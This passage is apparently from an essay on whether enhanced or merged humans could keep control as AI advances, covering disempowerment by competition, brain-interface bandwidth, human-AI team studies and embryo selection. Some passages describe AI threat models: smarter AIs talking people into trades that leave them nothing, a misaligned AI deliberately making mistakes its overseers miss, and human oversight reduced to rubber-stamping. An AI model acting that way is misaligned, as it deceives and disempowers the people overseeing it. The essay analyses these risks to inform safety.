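Even a perfectly obedient AI could make its human partner redundant. As niplav points out, an AI that is worse than its human partner at most of the task usually limits what the pair can do, but once the AI becomes better, the human is the one who limits it. AIs working alone may then outcompete the pair, so good results from human-AI pairs today are weak evidence of how pairs with much stronger AI would perform.

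Suppose that an AI takes one minute to reach a business decision and a person takes nine minutes to check it. The pair makes six decisions an hour, and an unsupervised AI makes 60. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the unsupervised AI makes 600 decisions an hour and the pair still makes fewer than seven. An implant that halved the checking time would raise the pair's rate to about 13. As with Amdahl's law, the slow step limits the overall speed. A firm gains from keeping the human check only if the check is worth more than the extra decisions the AI could make without it.

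Moravec expected the same pressure to act on uploaded people. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he believed they would be at a disadvantage because the human mind evolved for surroundings nothing like a digital environment. He thought more efficient robots would squeeze people out of existence unless governments intervened. Clark's comparison with working horses also applies. Better harnesses wouldn't have saved the jobs of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924.

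Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can't win this contest. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on their website, they ask what use it is for someone to control ten computers with her mind if an AI can control a million and work ten thousand times as fast. They call trying to keep up "doomed", although they still want to enhance people who could find some other way out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole societies, without assuming that any AI seeks power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies all this more cheaply, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has little to fear from a general strike. Losing influence in one area also makes people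 more likely to lose it in others, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying against the laws that protect workers.

Merging would help against gradual disempowerment only if a merged person offered something the AI couldn't offer alone. Otherwise an employer would be paying for her biological half and getting nothing for it. This argument doesn't depend on the AI having goals, so it applies equally to AI tools, where the dilemma is weakest.

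Competition doesn't determine everything, though. Some customers will pay extra for a human doctor or judge. An owner may also accept lower profits to stay in charge, at least while her rivals leave her enough to live on. A retired landlord can be worse than everyone else at every job and still collect the rent, because she legally owns the building. How much these exceptions help people depends mostly on what the law protects and who enforces it.

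### An extension that grows with the brain

The most detailed reply to de Garis is that the machine part could be built to work like a brain. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe such a device, which they call an exocortex. They were mainly interested in joining people's minds to one another and left many practical details open, but they give a fuller account than Musk or Altman of how a merge might work.

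The argument begins with evidence that most of the cortex uses variations of a single method for processing information. When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals into the region that normally handles sound, that region developed visual representations. Adult humans can learn to perceive images through a display that stimulates the tongue. If the method is general, engineers could make extra cortex without first having to understand hundreds of specialised regions.

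The extra cortex would then have to join the existing one. Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory called biased competition, in which regions of the cortex favour different interpretations, and an interpretation wins when other regions support it. Someone who sees a dark shape in the garden may hesitate between a cat and a plastic bag until she hears a faint meow. An exocortex that followed the same rules would compete like any other region, provided it had enough connections to the brain for either side to affect which interpretation wins. The brain and the exocortex would first have to learn what each other's signals meant, which would probably take months or years. After that, memories could spread into the exocortex, much as they already move from the hippocampus to the cortex, and the exocortex might eventually take over from an ageing brain.

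This approach avoids the dilemma because the exocortex learns as part of the person's mind from the beginning, so nobody connects her to a finished AI with goals of its own. It also weakens the argument from proportion. Even if the machine part became much larger than the brain, it might still share her goals because the two developed together.

Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that fully replacing a brain would mean replacing more than the cortex. Fear, hunger and affection depend partly on the other regions. Nobody knows whether those regions could still guide a cortex a thousand times its present size, or what would motivate an exocortex that kept working after they died.

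Like research on emulation, work on an exocortex could help people build dangerous brain-inspired AI, because a company that knew how to make extra cortex could build it without connecting it to a person.

An exocortex also doesn't solve the problem of competition, because it has to stay compatible with a brain, a constraint that a freely designed AI doesn't have. Sotala and Valpola themselves expect fierce selection among digital minds. They write that if employers can copy workers, someone a tenth of a percent better than the next best could end up with millions of times as many copies. Under that pressure, people might soon abandon a cautious, brain-like design.

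One of niplav's readers suggested leaving out AGI and connecting human brains to one another, with narrow AI only translating between them. This also avoids the dilemma, and the reader assumed it would be safe because people already share human values on average. But people who join minds over a shared cause may find that they disagree about what it means. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists who discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The linked group would also still have to deal with any AGI that someone else built.

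### Rules that protect people's place

Governments could change the terms of the competition by requiring a human decision at important points, or by guaranteeing people's property and income regardless of what they produce. In one proposal that Sotala and Yampolskiy review, Hanson relies on laws that both people and AIs would have an interest in upholding, especially property rights. Young people could in principle band together and take retired people's savings, but they don't, and Hanson suggests that humanity could retire in a similar way. In another proposal, Moravec would use taxes to support people and would legally require AIs to have programming that made them safe and obedient.

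A requirement that humans make the decisions can easily become a formality. An official who had to approve 600 decisions an hour would have six seconds for each, and she would soon be approving everything. Property rights are more durable because an owner doesn't have to keep up with anyone. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that much smarter AIs could talk people into a series of legal trades that left them with almost nothing. AIs that gained from trading with people might also gain more by replacing them with better trading partners.

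Somebody would have to enforce the rules against AIs that would otherwise break them. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that people and narrow AIs couldn't do this once AGIs had become very powerful, so the enforcers would have to include AGIs that reliably shared human values. Merged people could enforce the rules instead only if they kept pace with the strongest AIs, which competition makes doubtful. So the rules depend on solving alignment first, just as merging does.

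The exception is a rule that keeps AI weak enough for people to control, such as the cap on power that Sutskever would like. It would need international agreement, because a country that ignored the cap could gain a large advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy favour trying to regulate AGI research, since countries have managed to control many other technologies. If countries managed to enforce a cap on AI, it would provide most of the safety and remove much of the pressure to merge. Competition is therefore the objection that merging can't overcome by itself, even if the AI is obedient and the implant works perfectly.

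### What a temporary advantage could buy

A merge could be useful even if it worked only temporarily. Despite their doubts, Sotala and Yampolskiy include merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI risk. They prefer uploading to other forms of enhancement because a partly biological brain would remain slow. They think AGIs will probably eventually outperform uploads at everything, but that uploads might keep unsafe AGIs under control until people could build safe ones.

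If an enhancement makes people *k* times as effective, and AI doubles in effectiveness every *d* years, people stay level for roughly an extra *d* × log₂(*k*) years. If AI doubles every year, a twofold gain adds one year and a thousandfold gain adds about ten. Adding twenty years, roughly what Kurzweil hoped for, would take about a millionfold gain. If AI doubled every three months, even a thousandfold gain would add only two and a half years. The formula wrongly treats ability as a single quantity, but it shows why the speed of AI progress matters so much.

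Shulman thinks the available enhancements would keep people level with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI would be speeding up AI research while brains stayed much the same. Kurzweil expected people to keep up for far longer. In Shulman's view, enhancement would have to help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. The researchers who make those decisions could benefit from better memory or concentration without connecting their brains to the system they are trying to make safe.

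He also suggests that brain interfaces might let the leaders of the United States and China prove that they were telling the truth about an AGI treaty. This would address one of the main obstacles to slowing down, since neither government can be sure that the other isn't cheating. The devices would only have to read from the leaders' brains. Detecting a lie about something so complicated would be difficult, though, because each brain represents complex thoughts in its own way. A leader might also pass the test honestly because her officials had kept a project secret from her.

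## Do people keep control when they are paired with AI?

Nobody has built the kind of link that Musk or Sutskever has in mind, so nobody can test whether a person using it would stay in control. But researchers have measured how quickly people can pass information to machines, and how often people who work with AI notice its mistakes. Someone who had merged with an AI would need to do both well to stay in control.

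### How much information a person can send

Musk's case for implants depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine, measured in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one item out of eight takes three bits. In the game Twenty Questions, a good guesser can pick out one thing from about a million with 20 answers. The other player took a few seconds to think of it, so *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that player's rate at 10 bits per second or less.

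The Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Someone speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

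Blindfolded speedcubing suggests that slow fingers and mouths don't fully explain these rates. Competitors study a scrambled Rubik's Cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at just under 12 bits per second, even though this stage required almost no movement.

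Some estimates are higher. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, partly because estimates depend on how much predictable material a researcher subtracts. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts the ceiling at about 50 bits per second, although its author, Angle, runs an implant company, Paradromics, and might be expected to favour a higher number. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), of the New York Times, that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright, but he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for supervising an AI.

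### How implants compare

The best speech implants are still slower than a healthy voice. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), by Nicholas Card and colleagues, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years. When he tried to speak, it turned his brain activity into text at an average of 56 words a minute, and he rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. He was the only participant, as Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) points out.

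Speech implants have recently improved more in accuracy than in speed. The system in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) already reached 62 words a minute, but it got almost a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. The error rate in Card's formal tests was below 1%.

Other implants let people type by trying to move their paralysed fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports 22 words a minute for one user. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats Neuralink's claim that its users have reached 40. The table gives all these speeds in bits, using Zheng and Meister's conversion for typing of five characters to a word and one bit to a character.

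| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech implant | 56 | 4.7 | Card and colleagues |
| Typing implant, company claim | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla North |
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 | Scientific American |

Implants do better at moving a cursor. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, and Tesla North gives 8 to 10 as the usual range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. These are the company's own figures, and they come from hitting targets on a screen, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for language. Still, they suggest an implant can match a hand at a simple task.

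Paradromics advertises that its device can carry more than 200 bits of information per second, but a person couldn't necessarily make decisions at that rate.

### Whether the limit lies in the connection or the brain

For someone who can't move or speak, the connection is clearly what limits the speed of communication. A better implant could make Card's participant three times as fast before he reached the pace of ordinary conversation. For a healthy person, the evidence suggests that the brain is the limit. People take in information from a Rubik's Cube about as fast as they produce it by typing, and Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

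Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their inner life is much richer than anything they can say. People perhaps feel this because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, though they will think only one. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

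*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how a device could collect far more data without letting people say much more. An implant might detect a word someone is about to say, words she is reading silently, a reply she has decided not to give and several phrases she is still choosing between. All of this can help software predict what she will do, but it becomes communication only when she selects something and confirms that she means it. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer mistakes, and much smaller gains once the user's own choices limit the speed.

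The existing estimates don't prove that the brain has a fixed speed limit. As Jiang acknowledges, they all come from people using ordinary bodies, and there might be a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has found a way to measure. But someone should find such a stream before using it to justify brain surgery on healthy people.

People can control a machine even when they communicate with it slowly. Zheng and Meister describe a paralysed woman who could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as a request for a sip of beer, and leave the robot to work out the movements. An order to stop an AI needs only one bit. Knowing when to give that order is harder, because the person has to understand what the AI is doing.

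AI can also increase a person's output while reducing her share of it. Suppose an AI drafts four 200-word replies to a letter and she picks one. The reply contains about 1,000 bits by the typing formula, but her choice supplied only two. An implant could let her choose in half a second instead of three, so she would get through her letters much faster. Whether the replies still expressed her views would depend on how carefully she read the drafts.

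Reading is slow too. If an AI agent works overnight and leaves a 60,000-word record of what it did, someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four hours to read it. Sending the record directly to her brain would save time only if she could also understand it faster.

### How long a faster link would help

Progress in AI cancels out any fixed gain from a faster link, just as niplav says it does for supervision. If an implant made people ten times as fast while AI's ability doubled every four months, AI would make up the difference in about 13 months, after log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings.

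Going from a typist's 10 bits per second to Angle's ceiling of 50 is a fivefold gain, which would let people keep up with AI for about nine months. To keep up indefinitely, people would have to become eight times as fast every year, and nobody has proposed a way for a biological brain to do that.

The calculation assumes that an AI twice as able needs twice as much oversight, and that assumption may be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions a day and gets ten wrong, and a later version makes 1,000 and gets five wrong. The later version leaves its supervisor fewer mistakes to correct, but she has to find one bad decision in every 200 instead of one in ten, and she may stop checking the decisions.

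Oversight is also easier in some fields than in others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof no matter how capable the AI that wrote it is, but nobody can be sure for decades whether a pension reform was wise. An AI that was trying to hide its mistakes would need more oversight as it became more capable, perhaps much more than the calculation allows for. No one has measured how the need for oversight grows, so the 13 months are best read as an illustration of how little a one-off gain achieves against steady doubling.

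### Whether people and AI do better together

If people improved every decision an AI made, companies would have a good reason to keep them involved. The broadest evidence on whether people do this comes from older systems. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI pair with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

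On average, the pairs did worse than the human or the AI working alone, whichever was better at the task. The pooled effect (Hedges' g) was −0.23, or almost a quarter of a standard deviation. The pairs usually did better than the humans alone, so Martech Zone, a marketing site, was wrong to report that pairs do worse than either a human or an AI working alone.

Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone when they had to make a decision, such as a diagnosis, and did better when they were creating something, such as a piece of writing. Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more than the kind of task. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches, gives the example of identifying birds in photographs. People were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90% because the people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

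By contrast, when people had the final say in detecting fake hotel reviews, they were less accurate than the AI alone. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Clark (2024) says in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that people who perform a task poorly also supervise it poorly.

A small number of bad corrections is enough to do this much damage. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Someone who overruled it at random on 9% of the reviews would reduce accuracy from 73% to about 69%. To improve the result, a person has to be right more than half the time when they disagree with the AI. That becomes harder as the AI gets better, because it makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are probably less obvious.

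More recent experiments have used chatbots, which can explain their answers and respond to questions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams without it. This fits the earlier finding that AI helps people create things. But the experiment mainly compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much the people added to what the AI could do alone.

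Andrew Bean and colleagues tested chatbots both alone and with human users in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others ignored a correct suggestion among several wrong ones.

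This result gives some support to the case for merging, because the chatbots had the relevant knowledge but communication with users failed. With a direct link, the AI might have learned about a stiff neck that the user hadn't thought worth mentioning. The link would have been less help to users who received the right answer and didn't recognise it. The chatbots also dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

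### What happened to human-computer teams in chess

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines calculated equally well for both players, so Kasparov lost his usual advantage in calculation.

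In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat the best chess computers of the time. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers and were very good at deciding which one to trust in each kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than either human talent or a powerful computer.

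Chess programs have improved enormously since then, though people still tell this story to argue that humans and AI will always be stronger together. In a game at normal speed, a grandmaster who overrules a leading program today will almost always make the position worse. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the main international federation lets them use computers. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so it is difficult to tell whether the people contribute anything.

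In chess, the partnership worked while people could still see things the programs missed, much as with the bird photographs. It might last longer in work that lacks chess's fixed rules and clear goal. A town planner, for example, has to decide what matters as well as how to achieve it, and a program's better traffic predictions can't determine how much residents should value a quiet street.

Chess players stopped being useful to the programs they were paired with, without losing control in the ordinary sense, since a chess program does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off in the middle of a game. But a player who always follows the program can no longer judge for herself whether its moves are good. That hardly matters in chess, because the program has no goals other than hers, but she would need that judgement to protect herself from an AI whose goals might differ from her own.

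### Accepting mistakes and losing skills

A person who has the final say can still be swayed by an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

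The radiologists could reject any of the AI's suggestions. An implant that let someone veto an AI would likewise protect her only if she used the veto at the right times. Experience helped the radiologists, which suggests that people should learn to do a task well before they share it with an AI.

Sharing a task with AI may make people worse at doing it alone. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out adenomas. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after, when they used AI in some examinations but not others.

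After their clinics began using AI, doctors working without it found an adenoma in six fewer of every 100 patients than before. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the change appeared within months. But the researchers didn't randomly assign some clinics to go without AI, so something else may have contributed, such as a heavier workload or differences between the patients. The study also included only 19 doctors. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill people would lose in other work.

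People who learn a task with AI may never become skilled at it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged about 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with about 67% for the others. The test included finding errors in code, which someone supervising an AI programmer has to do. However, participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code.

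How much skill people lose depends partly on how they use AI. An airline can require its pilots to land by hand now and then, and a hospital could have its doctors do a set number of examinations without AI. These rules take time to follow, so they are easy to drop when competitors don't have them.

### What a brain link might change

All these people worked with an AI that was clearly separate from them. A doctor sees a box on the screen and knows the software drew it. In Musk's version of the merge, the AI's ideas would feel like the person's own, so the person would lose the most obvious sign that an idea needs checking. The mammography experiment suggests people defer too much even when they have that sign. Nobody has tested what happens without it, and people might examine an idea that seemed to be their own more critically than one from a machine.

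A permanent implant would also make it harder to practise without AI. The Polish doctors appear to have lost some of their skill even though they regularly worked without it. A doctor whose implant was always on would never examine a patient unaided, and she might not find out what she had forgotten until the device failed.

On the other hand, people who live with a link for years could learn to use it better than participants in short experiments have used chatbots. An exocortex of the kind Sotala and Valpola describe would learn alongside the brain from the start, so comparisons with a separate adviser may not apply to it. The experiments also involved AI that wasn't trying to deceive anyone. They can show that people miss unintentional mistakes, but a misaligned AI might deliberately make mistakes that people would miss.

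Researchers could learn something about whether people keep control from those who already have speech implants. With a participant's agreement, the software could occasionally replace the sentence she was trying to say with a plausible one she hadn't intended. Researchers could then measure how often she noticed, and check whether she noticed less often after a year of using the implant.

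## Can enhancement arrive before advanced AI?

To help with advanced AI, an enhancement has to arrive early enough to affect how people build it. Brain emulation is probably decades away, so the main candidates are implants and genetics. Implants work on adults, but so far they only restore lost abilities, such as speech, and none makes a healthy person a better thinker. Genetic methods might add more, but nobody has one strong enough to produce the researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, and children born through such a method would have to grow up first.

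### How far implants have come

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company relies on when it asks permission to sell a device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that Neuralink has had more than 30 participants so far. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) points out that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. The announcement didn't say how many people would take part or for how long. If recruitment took a year and follow-up took two, Neuralink would have results at the end of 2029. It could then apply to sell the device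 to people with severe paralysis.

The number of users is growing slowly. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company implanted three people in 2024 and had 21 participants by late January 2026, with trials open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. It has added perhaps ten more since then. Musk had promised much faster growth, writing on 31 December 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and make the surgery almost entirely automatic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*.

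Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Participants use it to play chess and run design software, and Neuralink is testing a way to summon Musk's AI assistant, Grok, by thinking "Hey Neuralink". One participant has fed himself with a robotic arm, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. A prototype in the company's speech trial has reached 75 words a minute, almost half the speed of ordinary conversation, but El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that neither scientists nor regulators have certified it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists an upcoming trial that will try to restore some vision.

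### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

All of these people had lost an ability that most people have. Neuralink claims to have exceeded normal ability only in cursor control, with its record of 11.32 bits per second. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that three participants beat the company's previous record of 10.39, and warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations. If independent tests confirmed the claim, they would show that someone with an implant can pick targets on a screen a little faster than most people can with a mouse, but not that the implant had improved anyone's reasoning.

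To show that, researchers would have to give implants to healthy people and find that they did better than similar people without them, which nobody has done. The nearest result concerns memory and comes from *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recorded brain activity during successful remembering in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. Short-term memory improved by about 37% over each patient's baseline. Epilepsy often damages memory, though, so the device may have restored some of the patients' lost ability.

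In August 2024, Musk predicted rates of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Reaching a million from 11.32 by August 2029 would require doubling the rate about every two months, but the last record was 9% higher than the one before. If Zheng and Meister are right that people can't make choices much faster than 10 bits per second, better hardware won't get a healthy user far past that.

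An implant might also improve thinking by adding connections between parts of the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million takes ten doublings, or 20 years if the number doubles every two years. Surgeons can't simply insert more of the same electrodes because, according to Benson-Tilsen, these kill more neurons than they record.

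Neuralink has at least considered an alternative, an interface made of living neurons, which it patented on 17 November 2026 (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would then grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them. This could avoid the damage that threads do, but the patent doesn't show that the design has worked in anyone.

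Software is improving faster than hardware. Neuralink used 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants to train an AI model that copes with day-to-day changes in brain signals. Some participants now recalibrate their implants for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. This makes the device much more pleasant to live with and gets more out of the same electrodes, but it doesn't provide the additional connections that enhancement would need.

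### Interfaces without brain surgery

Few healthy people will want a hole in the skull, so several companies are trying to build brain-computer interfaces that don't require one. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which it hopes will reach more neurons than electrodes can, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The company is still at an early research stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* describes a goal set "over decades", with medical uses first and consumer devices later. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded to merge humans with machines, is therefore planning on a longer timescale than many forecasts give for advanced AI.

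Smaller competitors are pursuing similar goals with less money. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Kurzweil once imagined tiny robots communicating with neurons. He now advises Subsense, which wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would do something similar, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

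*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives the boldest timeline, predicting that within a couple of years people will talk to AIs mainly by thought. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to work for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text, and she presents her scenes of the future as optimistic. In one, set in 2027, she glances at a chart and feels confused by its labels, and a model reading her brain signals sends her AI agent a polite request to fix them. The model writes the request partly from its knowledge of language and of what she tends to say. This could save her a lot of typing, but it would not help her judge whether the agent's work was right.

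### What embryo selection can add

Parents can already buy embryo selection for intelligence, and a simple formula gives the approximate gain:

expected gain = (expected best of *n* draws, in standard deviations) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

*R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score predicts, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *R*² is divided by two because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.05, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points.

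Better scores help more than extra embryos do. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains over 12% of the variation in IQ, and he thinks genes account for at least 70%. The table shows the gain from scores that explain 5%, 12%, and 70%, the last being a hypothetical perfect score.

| Embryos | 5% predicted | 12% predicted | 70% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points | 10.3 points |
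| 10 | 3.7 points | 5.7 points | 13.7 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.2 points | 22.3 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 11.9 points | 28.8 points |

A normal IVF cycle produces far fewer than a hundred usable embryos. Researchers hope to remove that limit by making eggs from stem cells, but even selecting from a thousand embryos with a perfect polygenic score would yield slightly less than the 30 to 50 IQ points that advocates of strong amplification want.

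Companies tend to quote gains near the top of what the formula allows. In 2024 the Guardian's *US startup charging couples to ‘screen embryos for IQ’* reported that Heliospect Genomics claimed an average gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. Under the formula, a six-point gain would require a score that predicts about 13.5% of the variation. Other companies have since entered the market. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Growing Obsession With Having Smarter Babies* (Elinson, 2025) reported that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, a geneticist at the Hebrew University who doesn't sell the service, told Elinson that parents might gain three or four points on average.

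Carmi had worked on one of the most careful independent checks. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores of the time. It also looked at large families with grown children and found that in most of them the child with the highest score for height wasn't the tallest. Scores have improved since 2019, but parents who pay for screening still can't know how much any one child will gain.

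All these figures may be too high, because scores predict less well within families than between them. Scores partly reflect family background. For example, parents with certain genes may also provide more books, but all their embryos would grow up in the same home. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam et al., 2019) compared fraternal twins and found that for intelligence and school achievement, the scores' predictions were about 60% stronger between families than within them. If that ratio applied to the example with ten embryos, the gain would fall from 3.7 points to about 2.3. None of the companies has published IQ test results for children born this way, and most of those children are still very young.

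### Methods that might add 30 to 50 points

Benson-Tilsen agrees that choosing among a few embryos is too weak. He wants to build up favourable variants over several steps before a pregnancy begins. One way is to edit stem cells. Another is iterated meiotic selection, in which technicians would put cells in a dish through meiosis, the cell division that shuffles genes and normally produces eggs and sperm. They would then combine the cells with the best scores and repeat, achieving the effect of several generations of breeding in a few months. He estimates that this would cost very roughly $100,000 if somebody works out how to trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in the laboratory.

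He calculates that such methods could raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains more than a ninth of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at more than √(1/9), or one third, so this increase would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With Selzam's ratio, the gain would be about 31 points. A larger uncertainty is that the variants' effects may not keep adding up at such an extreme. Researchers have measured them in ordinary combinations, and no living person has a score near ten standard deviations above average.

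Even a gain of 50 IQ points might not produce the people he has in mind. His stated goal is many people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. If IQs worldwide followed a bell curve around 100, fewer than one person alive today would be expected to score that high. A 50-point gain would bring a child to 205 only if she would otherwise have had an IQ of 155. It would bring a child of average IQ to 150, a level that about 3.5 million people would already reach on the same bell curve.

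The main technical obstacle is epigenetic. Eggs, sperm and embryos carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks. Nobody yet knows how to correct them reliably enough for a healthy child to develop. Whether the editing itself is safe is a separate question.

### When the first enhanced people would grow up

Suppose strong genetic methods take five to ten years to develop, starting in 2027. Doctors could then use them from 2032 to 2037, and the first children would be born about a year later and turn 22 in about 2055 to 2060. Von Neumann finished his doctorate at 22, so that is a reasonable age for an exceptional person to begin original research. If a few began at 16, the dates would be 2049 to 2054. Parents who use today's embryo selection in 2027 would have a 22-year-old in about 2050, but the child would have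 gained only a few IQ points.

Forecasts for AI cover a wide range of dates, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028. This milestone requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a reading comprehension test, and learn an old Atari game. They expected the first general AI system in October 2032. That system also has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car. On that forecast, the first strongly enhanced adults would arrive 23 to 28 years after the first general AI system. Both milestones would probably come before superintelligence.

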